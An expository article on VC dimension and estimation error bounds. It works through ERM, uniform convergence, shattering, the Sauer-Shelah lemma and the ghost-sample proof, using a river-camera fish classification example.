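# VC dimension bounds on estimation error and the comparison of hypothesis classes

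## What is estimation error, and why bound a whole class at once?

Statistical learning theory is the mathematical study of how well a rule that fits a set of examples will do on new ones. One of its central quantities is the estimation error, the gap in performance between the rule a learning procedure picks from a set of candidates and the best rule in that set. Around 1970, two Soviet mathematicians, Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, found a way to bound this gap for any source of data. Their bound shrinks as the number of examples increases and grows with the richness of the set of candidates, which they measured by a number now called the VC dimension after their initials. People can use such a bound to compare a small set of simple rules with a large set of flexible ones.

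### A camera in a river

The theory's basic case is yes-or-no classification. Suppose a camera in a coastal river photographs whatever swims past, and a conservation project wants to count the European seabass. Someone labels a batch of pictures by hand as seabass or not, and a program has to label the rest. The example comes from Sterkenburg's *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (2026), which reduces each picture to two numbers, the relative size of the main object and the average brightness.

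The theory assumes that a fixed but unknown source produces pictures with their correct labels, and that each labelled picture is an independent draw. The source may be noisy, so a picture of a seabass and a picture of a salmon can have the same size and brightness. A rule is any function that assigns one of the two labels to every possible picture. The true error of a rule h, written true(h), is the probability that h mislabels a new draw. We can't compute it because we don't know the source, but we can compute the training error, train(h), which is the fraction of the m labelled examples that h gets wrong.

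The hypothesis class, H, is the set of rules the program may choose from, fixed before the data arrive. In the river example, H might contain 1,000 rules of the form "seabass if the object fills more than t thousandths of the frame", with t an integer from 0 to 999. Empirical risk minimization (ERM) returns a rule in H with the lowest training error, breaking ties arbitrarily.

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail in practice. If a fish stays in front of the camera for twenty pictures, the pictures will be nearly identical and contain about as much information as one.

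### Two parts of one error

Call the rule that ERM chooses c, and the best rule in the class, the one with the lowest true error, b. Then

true(c) = true(b) + [true(c) − true(b)].

The first term is the approximation error and the term in brackets is the estimation error. If the best cut-off mislabels 12 per cent of all pictures and ERM lands on one that mislabels 15 per cent, the approximation error is 0.12 and the estimation error is 0.03. More labelled pictures can reduce only the estimation error. To reduce the approximation error, the project has to allow other rules, such as ones that also use brightness.

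Sources define the first term differently. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) defines it as above. Two sets of lecture notes, *Some Statistical Learning Theory* (Zhu, 2019) and *Statistical Learning Theory* (Sutherland, 2025), subtract the Bayes error from that quantity. The Bayes error is the lowest error any rule can achieve, and it is above zero when the labels are noisy. The estimation error is the same under both conventions.

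Sutherland illustrates the two parts of the error with curves and squared error instead of labels and mistakes. The data are noisy points around a cubic curve. The best-fitting straight line has a test error of 1.22, most of it approximation error, because no straight line can match a cubic curve. The best-fitting cubic has a test error of 0.34. A fitted polynomial of degree 14 has a training error of 0.00 but a test error above 778,000. Polynomials of degree 14 include every cubic, so the class contains the cubic with test error 0.34, but least squares did not choose it.

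The estimation error is easily confused with the generalization gap. The estimation error is the difference in true error between the chosen rule and the best rule in the class, while the gap is the difference between one rule's true error and its training error. Sutherland mentions that a course at the University of British Columbia used to call the gap "approximation error", and tells students to forget that usage. Either quantity can be large when the other is near zero. A program that ignores its data and always returns the same bad cut-off has a gap near zero and a large estimation error. If all the rules in a class are equally bad, the estimation error is zero, however wide the gap. Testing the chosen rule on a fresh batch of labelled pictures gives a direct estimate of its gap but not of its estimation error, because nobody knows how well the best rule would have done.

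### A lucky rule

The training error of a rule h chosen before looking at the data is a sound guide to its true error. Each labelled picture is an independent trial on which the rule errs with probability true(h), so train(h) is an average of m independent zeros and ones with mean true(h). By the law of large numbers, train(h) approaches true(h) as m grows. According to Zhu, in at least 95 per cent of samples the true error exceeds the training error by no more than 0.39 for 10 examples, 0.12 for 100, 0.04 for 1,000 and 0.01 for 10,000.

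ERM chooses its rule after seeing the data, by searching the class for a low training error. A low training error can come from a low true error or from luck. Abu-Mostafa's lecture slides illustrate the role of luck with coins. A fair coin tossed ten times shows ten heads about once in a thousand attempts. If 1,000 fair coins are tossed ten times each, the chance that at least one shows ten heads is a little over 60 per cent.

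The same calculation applies if we replace the coins with rules. Let H consist of 1,000 rules that label pictures by arbitrary patterns, unrelated to fish and to each other, so that each has a true error of one half. Given ten labelled pictures, the chance that some rule gets all ten right is again a little over 60 per cent, and ERM will return such a rule. The gap between its training error and its true error is one half, but its estimation error is zero because no rule in the class has a lower true error. Now suppose we add one useful rule, with a true error of 0.1. It makes at least one mistake on ten pictures about 65 per cent of the time. If it does, and some worthless rule gets all ten right, ERM returns a worthless rule instead. This happens in about 40 per cent of samples, and the estimation error is then 0.4.

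With a rich enough class, more data do not help. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David construct a rule for judging the taste of papayas that can also be applied to fish. It answers "seabass" if a picture's size and brightness exactly match those of a training picture of a seabass, and "no seabass" otherwise. If size and brightness vary continuously, the same values never appear twice, so the rule makes no mistakes on the training pictures but misses every seabass afterwards. If half the passing objects are seabass, its true error is one half, no matter how many training pictures there are.

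Suppose the class consists of all such rules, one for each finite list of points. For any one rule fixed in advance, the law of large numbers implies that its sample error is close to its true error on all but a small share of large samples. But for every sample, the class contains a rule that memorizes it, whose sample error is far below its true error, and ERM may well return that rule. If the class also contains a rule with zero true error, both rules make no mistakes on the sample, and the estimation error is one half if ERM picks the memorizing rule.

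### Uniform convergence

ERM therefore needs a sample on which no rule in the class has a large gap. *On the Uniform Convergence of Relative Frequencies of Events to Their Probabilities* (Vapnik and Chervonenkis, 1971) starts from the same need. Bernoulli's theorem, the oldest law of large numbers, concerns the frequency of one event, but many applications require estimating the probabilities of a whole class of events from a single sample. In classification, each rule corresponds to one event, that the rule makes a mistake.

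A class has the uniform convergence property if for every accuracy ε and every allowed probability of failure δ, both between 0 and 1, there is a number of examples from which on, whatever the source, a sample satisfies

|true(h) − train(h)| ≤ ε for every h in H

with probability at least 1 − δ. The order of the words matters. By the law of large numbers, for every rule most samples are good. Under uniform convergence, most samples are good for every rule. The memorizing class meets the first condition and fails the second.

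On a good sample the estimation error of ERM is at most 2ε. The proof takes three inequalities:

1. true(c) ≤ train(c) + ε, because the gap of c is at most ε.
2. train(c) ≤ train(b), because ERM chose c, and no rule in the class has a lower training error.
3. train(b) ≤ true(b) + ε, because the gap of b is at most ε.

Chained together, they give true(c) ≤ true(b) + 2ε. A bound on the gap between the two measures of each rule therefore also bounds the estimation error, which is the difference between true(c) and true(b). This holds even if the source is noisy or the class contains no good rule, because the argument only compares c with b.

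The argument involves only two gaps between sample error and true error, which Sutherland treats separately. One is the overfitting of the chosen rule c, and the other is the gap for b, the best rule in H. Since b depends on the source and not on the sample, the law for a single fixed rule is enough to control its gap. We need to control the whole class only because c could be any member of H.

### The bound for a finite class

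If H is finite, uniform convergence follows from two standard facts. The first is Hoeffding's inequality, which attaches a number to the law of large numbers. For one fixed rule and m independent examples, the probability of a sample on which the gap exceeds ε is at most 2 exp(−2mε²). Call these the bad samples of that rule. The second fact is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events occurs is no greater than the sum of their probabilities. Write |H| for the number of rules. The probability of a sample that is bad for at least one rule is then at most

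2|H| exp(−2mε²).

Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with ln for the natural logarithm,

ε = √( ln(2|H|/δ) / (2m) ).

With the 1,000 cut-offs, 10,000 labelled pictures and δ = 0.05, 2|H|/δ is 40,000, so ε = √(ln(40,000)/20,000) ≈ 0.023. In at least 95 per cent of samples, every cut-off's training error is within 2.3 percentage points of its true error, and the cut-off that ERM picks is at most 4.6 points worse than the best. Treating b as a fixed rule, as Sutherland's split allows, lowers the 4.6 to about 3.7 at the same δ.

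The bound grows slowly with the number of rules, because that number enters the formula only through its logarithm. The same formula gives 0.014 for a single rule fixed in advance, 0.023 for a thousand rules and 0.030 for a million. Greater accuracy requires much more data, and guaranteeing an estimation error of at most one percentage point for the 1,000 cut-offs takes about 212,000 labelled pictures. With ten pictures and 1,000 rules, the formula gives ε = 0.73, which is large enough, as it should be, to allow for a worthless rule that gets all ten right.

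ERM needs much less data if some rule in the class has zero true error, which is called the realizable case. It then always returns a rule with no training mistakes, so it can fail only if a rule with true error above ε also makes none. Such a rule classifies m independent examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, which is below exp(−εm). By the union bound, m = ln(|H|/δ)/ε examples are enough to keep the probability that any such rule does this to at most δ. For the cut-offs and one percentage point, that is about 1,000 pictures instead of 212,000. As Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, the argument only rules out that a bad rule makes no training mistakes, and does not estimate the error of every rule.

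Zhu applies the finite-class bound to bellwether counties. The United States has had 56 presidential elections in Zhu's count, and about 3,100 counties. Treat each county as a rule that predicts the national winner, and suppose that somebody has found one with a perfect record. How far can one trust it next time? With δ = 0.05 the bound on its true error is 0.31, and the sharper argument for rules without mistakes improves that to about 0.20. Neither is much of a recommendation, and a little arithmetic supports the caution. If every county had a true error of 10 per cent, with each election an independent trial, about eight of the 3,100 would still have a perfect record by luck. (Real elections are of course not independent draws from a fixed source, as Zhu's "great simplifications" concedes.)

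The weak point of the proof is the union bound, which adds up the probabilities of bad samples for different rules as though no sample could be bad for more than one. The cut-offs at 300 and 301 thousandths disagree on hardly any picture, so a sample that is bad for one is nearly always bad for the other, but the sum counts it twice. For an infinite class the sum is infinite. One way to get a finite bound is to count only the rules that a computer can represent with 64-bit numbers. A rule based on whether a picture falls inside a rectangle of sizes and brightnesses has four adjustable numbers, so a computer can represent at most 2^256 such rules, and with 10,000 pictures the formula still gives an ε of about 0.095. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David recommend this method for rough estimates, but the bound then depends on the machine's number format, which is irrelevant to classifying fish. The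 VC dimension replaces the count of rules with a measure of how many different labellings they can produce.

### Probably approximately correct

Computer scientists call guarantees of this form "probably approximately correct", or PAC. A class is PAC learnable if there is an algorithm that, for every ε and δ and every source for which the class contains a perfect rule, returns a rule with true error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ, given enough examples. "Approximately" refers to ε and "probably" to δ. The number of examples may depend on ε, δ and the class, but not on the source. The agnostic version drops the assumption of a perfect rule and requires the chosen rule's true error to be within ε of the lowest in the class. The calculation for finite classes shows that ERM learns every finite class in the agnostic sense from 2 ln(2|H|/δ)/ε² examples.

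The idea goes back to Valiant's *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which uses a single parameter for both error and confidence, though Valiant remarked that two would be more precise. When the parameter is 100, the algorithm must, with probability at least 99 per cent, return a program that misses at most 1 per cent of the positive examples. The program must also never accept a negative example. Valiant illustrated the reasoning with an urn. Suppose it holds a huge number of marbles of ten types, in unknown proportions. By his bound, about 2,900 random draws are enough to be 99 per cent sure that the types drawn account for all but 1 per cent of the marbles. The proportions do not matter, because a type that the draws miss is very probably rare, so missing it does little harm.

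Valiant also required that the algorithm finish in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The bounds on estimation error don't cover running time. They apply to a learner that finds the rule with the lowest training error, which can be infeasible. Valiant pointed out that if secure ciphers exist, some functions that are easy to compute are impossible to learn in a reasonable time.

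The probability in a PAC guarantee concerns the draw of the sample. In Zhu's terms, some of the training sets that the source might produce are good and the rest are bad, and δ limits the probability of drawing a bad one. Once the pictures have been collected, the sample is either good or bad, and the true error of the chosen cut-off is fixed. If that cut-off mislabels 4 per cent of the training pictures, the guarantee does not imply that its true error is below 6.3 per cent with probability 0.95. Sterkenburg stresses that a conclusion about this particular cut-off takes a further step of reasoning, and names two from the history of statistics. Following Ronald Fisher, one can argue that either the true error is below 6.3 per cent or the sample is of a kind that turns up at most one time in twenty. Following Jerzy Neyman, one can adopt the policy of always trusting the bound, knowing that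 the policy will go wrong in at most 5 per cent of its uses.

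## How does the VC dimension measure the capacity of a class?

The union bound adds one term for each rule, so it fails if the cut-off t in the river example can be any real number instead of one of 1,000 integers. Suppose the project has 10,000 labelled pictures, all of different sizes. The labels a rule assigns change only when t passes one of these sizes, so the infinitely many cut-offs produce only 10,001 different labellings of the pictures. Two cut-offs between the same neighbouring sizes agree on every picture and therefore have the same training error.

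### Counting labellings

There are 2^m ways to give m points one of two labels each, so even an infinite class produces only finitely many labellings of a sample. That ceiling is no help by itself. When Sutherland (2025), in *Growth Functions and VC Dimension*, puts 2^m into a bound on the average size of the largest gap in the class, the result is about 1.2 for every m, and no gap can exceed 1 anyway. A useful bound needs a count that grows much more slowly than 2^m. The count for the cut-offs does: 2^10,000 is a number with 3,011 digits, against 10,001 labellings. (Two rules that agree on the sample can still have different true errors. The proof of the VC bound gets round this by comparing the sample with an imaginary second one.)

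The growth function of a class, written G(m), is the largest number of different labellings that its rules can produce on m points. Because the maximum is taken over all ways of placing the points, G(m) does not depend on the unknown source. For cut-offs on picture size, G(m) = m + 1, although they would produce only two labellings if every picture had the same size. Vapnik and Chervonenkis gave this example, with rays on a line in place of cut-offs, and also gave one at the opposite extreme. If the rules are all the open subsets of the interval from 0 to 1, then G(m) = 2^m for every m, because one can put a tiny open interval around each point that should get a "yes" and leave out the rest.

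### Shattering

A class shatters a set of points if its rules produce every possible labelling of them. The VC dimension, d, is the size of the largest set that the class shatters, and it is infinite if the class shatters arbitrarily large sets.

*A Tutorial on Support Vector Machines for Pattern Recognition* (Burges, 1998) describes capacity as the ability to learn any training set without error. A class that shatters a set of points has this ability on that set. If a class shatters a set of 20 pictures, then for any labels on the first ten, it contains rules that match those labels and give the other ten any combination of labels, so the first ten labels carry no information about the rest. The class of memorizing rules, one for each finite list of points, has infinite VC dimension because, for any finite set of points, every subset is the list of some rule.

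To prove that a class has VC dimension d, one finds a set of d points that it shatters and then shows that it shatters no set of d + 1 points. As Zhao stresses, one shattered set of d points is enough, even if the class fails to shatter others. The second step must cover every set of d + 1 points, but larger sets need no separate check, because a class that shatters a set also shatters all of its subsets.

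The class of cut-offs has VC dimension 1. It shatters a set containing one picture of an object of size 300, because a cut-off of 200 labels the picture "seabass" and a cut-off of 400 labels it "no seabass". No pair of pictures can be shattered, because no cut-off labels the smaller object "seabass" and the larger one "no seabass".

Suppose the project replaces the cut-off with an interval because the river also contains seals. It now answers "seabass" if the size lies between a and b. Intervals shatter the sizes 300 and 500, since an interval can cover both, either one alone, or neither. With three sizes, no interval covers the smallest and the largest without the one in the middle, so the VC dimension of intervals is 2.

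With size and brightness together, each picture is a point in a plane, and a half-plane rule draws a straight line and answers "seabass" on one side of it, which may be either side. Take three points that do not lie on one line. A line can cut off any one of them from the other two, and swapping the sides reverses the labels, which makes six labellings. A line that leaves all three on the same side supplies the remaining two. So half-planes shatter these three points. (They do not shatter three points in a row, for the same reason that intervals don't, but one good set is enough.)

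For any four points, there is a labelling that no half-plane can produce. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, or on the segment between two of them, that labelling is "no seabass" for this point and "seabass" for the others. Any half-plane that contains the others must also contain this point. Otherwise, the four points are the corners of a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross, and the labelling is "seabass" for the two ends of one diagonal and "no seabass" for the two ends of the other. The crossing point would then have to lie on both sides of the line. Because half-planes can produce every labelling of some sets of three points but of no set of four, their VC dimension is 3.

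Rectangles with sides parallel to the axes have VC dimension 4. They shatter four points arranged in a diamond, but they cannot shatter any set of five points. A rectangle that contains a leftmost, a rightmost, a highest and a lowest point of the set contains all five, so it cannot leave out a remaining point.

### Half-spaces and curved boundaries

If each picture is described by n numbers instead of two, the counterpart of a half-plane is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary in n dimensions. The class of half-spaces has VC dimension n + 1. A 16 by 16 image has 256 raw pixels, so the class of half-spaces on those pixels has VC dimension 257.

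The proof of the lower bound uses the origin and the n points one unit along each axis, each labelled +1 or −1. Sutherland sets the weight on each axis to the label of its point, adds half the origin's label, and classifies each point by the sign of the total. At the origin, the total is half the origin's label. At every other point, it is that point's label plus or minus one half, which has the same sign as the label. The classifier can therefore produce every labelling of these n + 1 points.

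For the upper bound, by linear algebra, any n + 2 points can be assigned numbers, not all zero, such that the numbers sum to zero and the points, each multiplied by its number, also sum to zero. If the points with positive numbers form one group and those with negative numbers form another, some weighted average of the first group equals some weighted average of the second. A half-space that contains all of one group also contains this shared average, so it cannot exclude all of the other group. The crossing diagonals are a special case.

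Small changes in a class's definition can change its VC dimension. If the boundary must pass through the origin, the VC dimension falls to n, whether points on the boundary count as inside or outside. If the class contains both the rules that include their boundary and the rules that exclude it, the VC dimension goes back up to n + 1. Do, Bhusal and colleagues (2026) prove this last result in *VC-Dimension and Generalization in Geometric Machine Learning with Applications to Active Learning* and add that textbooks generally miss the distinction. On a line, for example, the four rules x ≥ 0, x > 0, x ≤ 0 and x < 0 shatter the points 0 and 1.

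Half-spaces also settle the case of curved boundaries. A polynomial separator of degree 2 in the plane answers "seabass" wherever

a + bx + cy + ex² + fxy + gy² > 0,

so its boundary can be an ellipse, a parabola or a hyperbola. Treat x, y, x², xy and y² as five separate coordinates. In that five-dimensional space the rule is a half-space, so the VC dimension is at most 6. To see that it is exactly 6, take the points (0,0), (1,0), (2,0), (0,1), (1,1) and (0,2). The only polynomial of degree 2 or less that is zero at all six has all its coefficients equal to zero. It follows that one can choose the six coefficients to give the polynomial any six values at these points, and therefore any six signs.

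An exercise in *Understanding Machine Learning* generalizes the argument. If each rule in a class answers "yes" wherever a particular function from a vector space is positive, and every function in the space gives a rule, the VC dimension of the class equals the dimension of the space. For polynomials of degree at most k in one variable, this is k + 1, so the signs of the degree-14 polynomials that overfitted a cubic curve would have VC dimension 15. The class that allows polynomials of every degree has infinite VC dimension.

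### Why counting parameters can mislead

In nearly all of these examples, d equals the number of parameters in the rule: one for a cut-off, four for a rectangle, and six coefficients for a quadratic boundary. A one-parameter class that Burges credits to Levin and Denker shows that the number of parameters can be a very poor guide to d. The rule with parameter α answers "yes" at x if sin(αx) is positive and "no" otherwise.

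This class shatters any number of the points 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and so on. For a given labelling, α is π plus 10^i × π for every i at which the i-th point should get a "no". For the labels yes, no, yes on the first three points, α = π(1 + 100) = 101π. At 0.1 the sine is sin(10.1π), which equals sin(0.1π) and is positive. At 0.01 it is sin(1.01π), which is negative, and at 0.001 it is sin(0.101π), which is positive. In general, a "no" at the i-th point adds half a turn there, which flips the sign. It adds a whole number of full turns at earlier points, which changes nothing, and too little at later points to change the sign. The decimal digits of α/π record the labels, and the VC dimension is infinite because α/π can have as many digits as there are points.

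The sine class does not shatter every small set. For example, it cannot give the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 the labels yes, yes, no, yes. Up to full turns, the first two labels force the angle α to lie between 0 and π/2, and the third forces it to be at least π/3. The angle at the fourth point then lies between 4π/3 and 2π, where the sine is negative. Failing to shatter one set does not lower a class's VC dimension, which depends only on whether the class can shatter some set of each size.

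Do and colleagues also found a discrepancy between the number of parameters and the VC dimension in a class that people might well use. Each rule in the class answers "yes" within a certain distance of a centre. With ordinary straight-line distance in n dimensions, the class has n + 1 parameters, the centre and the radius, and VC dimension n + 1. If one measures distance by adding up the differences along the axes, the number of parameters is the same but the VC dimension is at least roughly 5n/3. In 300 dimensions, that is 301 parameters and a VC dimension of about 500 or more. The number of parameters can also exceed the VC dimension. Rules that answer "seabass" if the size exceeds s + t have two parameters, but the class has VC dimension 1.

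The VC dimension of a finite class H is at most log2 |H|, because shattering d points takes at least 2^d rules, one for each labelling. The true value can be far lower. For the 1,000 integer cut-offs, the bound is 9 after rounding down, and the VC dimension is 1. For the 2^256 rectangles that a computer can represent with four 64-bit numbers, the bound is 256 and the VC dimension is 4. If α in the sine class has to be a 64-bit number, there are at most 2^64 rules and the VC dimension is at most 64, so the class's infinite VC dimension depends on the unlimited precision of a real number.

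### The Sauer-Shelah lemma

By definition G(m) = 2^m as long as m is no larger than d, and G(m) falls short of 2^m afterwards. The Sauer-Shelah lemma limits how large it can still be. If a class has VC dimension d, then for every m

G(m) ≤ C(m,0) + C(m,1) + … + C(m,d),

where C(m,i) is the number of ways to choose i of the m points. For d = 3 and m = 10 the sum is 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176, out of 1,024 possible labellings. Once m is at least d, the sum is no larger than (em/d)^d, with e ≈ 2.718, which is easier to handle in formulas but cruder. In the same example it comes to about 744.

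Sutherland derives the lemma from a stronger result due to Pajor, that on any finite set of points, a class produces at most as many labellings as there are subsets it shatters, including the empty set. The lemma follows because a class of VC dimension d shatters no subset with more than d points, and the sum is the number of subsets with at most d points. For intervals on three points, both numbers are seven. The intervals produce every labelling except "yes, no, yes", and they shatter the empty set, the three single points and the three pairs.

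The proof of Pajor's statement is by induction on the number of labellings. If there is only one, the class shatters the empty set and the statement holds. If there are more, some point x gets a "yes" in some labellings and a "no" in others, which splits the labellings into two groups. Each group is smaller than the whole, so by the induction hypothesis it shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings. None of these subsets contains x, because x has the same label throughout a group. When we add the two groups' counts, a subset T that only one group shatters is counted once. If both groups shatter T, it is counted twice, but the whole class then shatters two subsets, T and T with x added, because it can combine every labelling of T with either label for x. So the class shatters at least as many subsets as it has labellings.

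Half-planes have d = 3, but on ten points they produce at most 92 labellings, fewer than the upper bound of 176 from Sauer's lemma. Thomas Cover solved this counting problem in 1965 for flat boundaries in any number of dimensions, and *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)* (Orhan, 2014) presents the solution by adding one point at a time. In the plane, suppose we add a new point to m old ones, with no three of the points on a line. Every labelling of the old points extends to the new one in at least one way. It extends in both ways exactly when a line through the new point can produce it, since a slight shift of that line puts the point on either side. As a line makes one full turn around the new point, it crosses each of the m old points twice, so it produces 2m labellings. Adding the new point therefore raises the count by 2m. The counts are 2, 4, 8, 14, 22 and so on, reaching 92 at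 ten points, and the general formula is m² − m + 2 for m points in total.

The gap between 92 and 176 comes from geometry. The lemma uses only the class's VC dimension, and some classes of VC dimension 3 do reach 176, such as the class of all rules that output "yes" on at most three points and "no" everywhere else.

### Who proved it

Vapnik and Chervonenkis (1971) published proofs of results that they had drafted in July 1966 and announced in 1968. The announcement included a version of the lemma without proof, most likely because of a three-page limit, according to Bottou's *In hindsight* (2013). Their version was weaker than Norbert Sauer's 1972 bound, which is the one used today. It states that a growth function either equals 2^m for every m or is at most m^(d+1) + 1. With d = 3 and m = 10, this allows 10,001 labellings, more than the 1,024 that exist, although a sharper count inside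 their proof gives fewer than 386.

Sauer got the question from Paul Erdős and told Bottou that he did not remember where Erdős had found it. Saharon Shelah published the result in the same year, for use in logic, and shares the credit with Micha Perles, who seems to have proved it twice after forgetting the first time. Accounts differ on who asked for the second proof. Sauer had heard that it was Shelah, who had forgotten too. *Understanding Machine Learning* repeats a story from the mathematician Gil Kalai that it was Benjy Weiss, who needed the lemma for ergodic theory. Bottou suspects that the 1968 announcement had reached some of these mathematicians indirectly, but concedes that this cannot be established.

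### From exponential to polynomial growth

Even the weaker 1971 version shows that, for a class with finite d, G(m) doubles with each new point up to d and then stays below a polynomial in m. Surprisingly, no class grows at a rate in between, such as 2 to the power √m.

| Points m | All labellings, 2^m | Limit from the lemma, d = 3 | Half-planes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | 14 |
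| 10 | 1,024 | 176 | 92 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1,351 | 382 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 166,751 | 9,902 |

Losing one labelling out of 16 has such a large effect because the loss recurs in every group of four points. Ten points contain 210 such groups. In each group the class misses at least one pattern, and each missing pattern rules out every labelling of the ten points that contains it, which is 64 out of 1,024. The excluded sets overlap heavily, but together they leave at most 176 labellings. As m increases, there are more groups, and they rule out a larger share of the labellings.

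In the bound on the error, the logarithm of such a count replaces the logarithm of the number of rules. For 10,000 pictures, the natural logarithm of G(m) is about 18 for half-planes, compared with about 6,900 for a class that shatters all 10,000.

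## Why does the bound grow with capacity and shrink with sample size?

The union bound for a finite class sums over rules, while the growth function G(m) counts labellings, so G(m) cannot simply replace |H|. Two cut-offs that label every picture in the sample alike can still have different true errors. Also, which cut-offs agree depends on the sample, whereas Hoeffding's inequality applies only to a rule fixed before the sample is drawn. Vapnik and Chervonenkis avoided both problems by removing the true error from the calculation.

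### A second, imaginary sample

Imagine a second batch of m labelled pictures, drawn from the same source independently of the first. Nobody has to collect it, and later authors call it the ghost sample. Write ghost(h) for the fraction of it that the rule h gets wrong. If m is at least 2/ε², then

P(some h in H has |true(h) − train(h)| > ε) ≤ 2 P(some h in H has |ghost(h) − train(h)| > ε/2).

Suppose that the first batch is bad, so that some rule h has a gap above ε. We found h by looking at the first batch, but the second batch is independent of the first, so we can treat h as fixed in advance when we measure its error on the second. That error, ghost(h), is an average of m independent zeros and ones, with a variance of at most 1/(4m). By Chebyshev's inequality, ghost(h) is more than ε/2 away from true(h) with probability at most 1/(mε²), which is no more than one half if m ≥ 2/ε². So for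 such m, ghost(h) is within ε/2 of true(h) at least half the time, and then it differs from train(h) by more than ε/2.

If ε = 0.1 and a rule has a training error of 0.05 and a true error of 0.16, at least half of all second batches give it an error between 0.11 and 0.21, which is at least 0.06 above its training error. A bad first batch is therefore followed by a disagreement of more than ε/2 at least half the time, so the probability of a bad first batch is at most twice the probability of such a disagreement. The condition on m does not weaken the result, because for smaller m the final bound is above 1.

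### Swapping pairs

We pair the first picture in one batch with the first in the other, the second with the second, and so on. For each pair, we toss a coin and swap the two pictures if it lands heads. All 2m pictures are independent draws from the same source, so the swaps don't change any probability. We can therefore draw the 2m pictures, hold them fixed, and treat the coin tosses as the only source of chance.

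For any one rule h, a pair affects ghost(h) − train(h) only if the rule gets exactly one of the pair's two pictures wrong. The coin then determines whether that mistake falls in the first batch or the second. So ghost(h) − train(h) is an average of m independent terms, each of which is either zero or equally likely to be +1 or −1. By Hoeffding's inequality for terms between −1 and 1, the average is more than ε/2 away from zero with probability at most 2 exp(−mε²/8). This calculation doesn't depend on the unknown source, so the result is distribution-free.

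Swapping pairs is a later simplification. Vapnik and Chervonenkis shuffled all 2m examples, so that the number of a rule's mistakes in the first half behaves like the number of red balls in a handful drawn from an urn. They got the same 2 exp(−mε²/8) but left out the derivation as a "simple but long computation". Seldin's textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) also splits the double sample at random, and proves this step with a version of Hoeffding's inequality for draws without replacement.

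### Counting the cases

With the 2m pictures fixed, two rules that label all of them alike make the same mistakes, so they have the same difference between the batches however the coins fall. The class may be infinite, but it produces at most G(2m) different labellings of the 2m pictures. The pictures settle this list before anybody tosses a coin, so the union bound is now legitimate. It gives at most 2G(2m) exp(−mε²/8) for the probability of a disagreement, and the ghost-sample step doubles that:

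P(some h in H has |true(h) − train(h)| > ε) ≤ 4 G(2m) exp(−mε²/8).

This is the VC inequality. Seldin explains it intuitively by grouping rules that label the sample identically. The sample can only guide the choice of group. Choosing a rule within that group doesn't depend on the sample, so it introduces no further bias, even if the group is infinite.

By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, G(2m) is at most (2em/d)^d for a class of VC dimension d, as long as 2m is at least d. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ε gives

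ε = √( (8/m) (d ln(2em/d) + ln(4/δ)) ).

The d in the numerator comes from the union bound over labellings. There are at most about m^d labellings, and taking the logarithm turns the exponent d into a factor. The m in the denominator comes from Hoeffding's inequality, because the average of m independent ±1 coin tosses typically differs from zero by about 1/√m. The bound is useful only if the logarithm of the number of labellings grows more slowly than m.

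The proof applies unchanged to the class of memorizing rules until the step that counts labelings. For this class, G(2m) = 2^(2m), whose natural logarithm is about 1.39m. The exponent −mε²/8 offsets only 0.125m of that even at ε = 1, so the bound on the probability increases with every additional example.

Vapnik and Chervonenkis also considered one source at a time. They took the base-2 logarithm of the number of labellings that a class produces on a sample of m points, averaged it over samples from that source, and called the result the entropy of the class. Training error converges to true error uniformly over the class if and only if the entropy divided by m tends to zero as m grows. If the ratio tends to a positive number, a large sample will almost certainly contain a shattered subset that makes up a fixed share of the sample, and some rule can fit one half of that subset perfectly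 and get the other half wrong.

Uniform convergence can therefore hold for some sources even when the class has infinite VC dimension. If the camera recorded only 50 different combinations of size and brightness, even the memorizing rules would produce at most 2^50 labellings of any sample. Their entropy would be at most 50, so uniform convergence would hold. The VC dimension does not reflect this because it has to cover every source.

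Vapnik and Chervonenkis also proved a stronger result for classes with finite d. The largest gap in the class tends to zero with probability one as the sample grows, because the bounds for m = 1, 2, 3 and so on have a finite sum. For cut-offs on a line, this is Glivenko's older theorem that the observed distribution of a quantity converges to its true distribution.

### What the formula gives

The table lists ε for δ = 0.05. With probability at least 95 per cent, no rule in the class has a gap larger than the listed ε.

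| VC dimension d | m = 1,000 | m = 10,000 | m = 100,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (cut-offs) | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.038 | 0.013 |
| 3 (half-planes) | 0.46 | 0.16 | 0.057 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.095 | 0.033 |
| 100 | above 1 | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.094 |

The bound on the estimation error of ERM is twice each figure. With 10,000 pictures, it is 0.33 for half-planes and 0.54 for a class of VC dimension 10. The second bound is vacuous, even though there are a thousand examples for every unit of VC dimension.

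In the table, ε depends almost entirely on the ratio of m to d. Ten times the capacity with ten times the data gives practically the same ε (0.095 and 0.094 in the last two rows). Ignoring the δ term, ε does not fall below one half until there are about 230 examples per unit of d. Quadrupling the data slightly less than halves ε. For d = 10, going from 10,000 to 40,000 examples lowers it from 0.269 to 0.144. The allowed probability of failure has much less effect, since lowering it from one in twenty to one in a million raises ε only from 0.269 to 0.285 for d = 10 and 10,000 examples.

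Much of the size of these numbers comes from the proof. With 10,000 pictures, the finite-class formula gave ε = 0.023 for the 1,000 integer cut-offs, and the new formula gives 0.11 for all cut-offs. The number of labellings explains little of this increase, since 20,000 pictures allow only 20,001 of them and the bound depends on the logarithm of that number. Most of the increase comes from the exponent, which was 2mε² for a finite class and is now mε²/8. Halving the permitted difference in the ghost-sample step makes the exponent four times smaller, and it shrinks by another factor of four because the terms range from −1 to 1 instead of from 0 to 1. Guaranteeing an estimation error of one percentage point takes about 7 million pictures for all cut-offs, compared with about 212,000 for the integer cut-offs.

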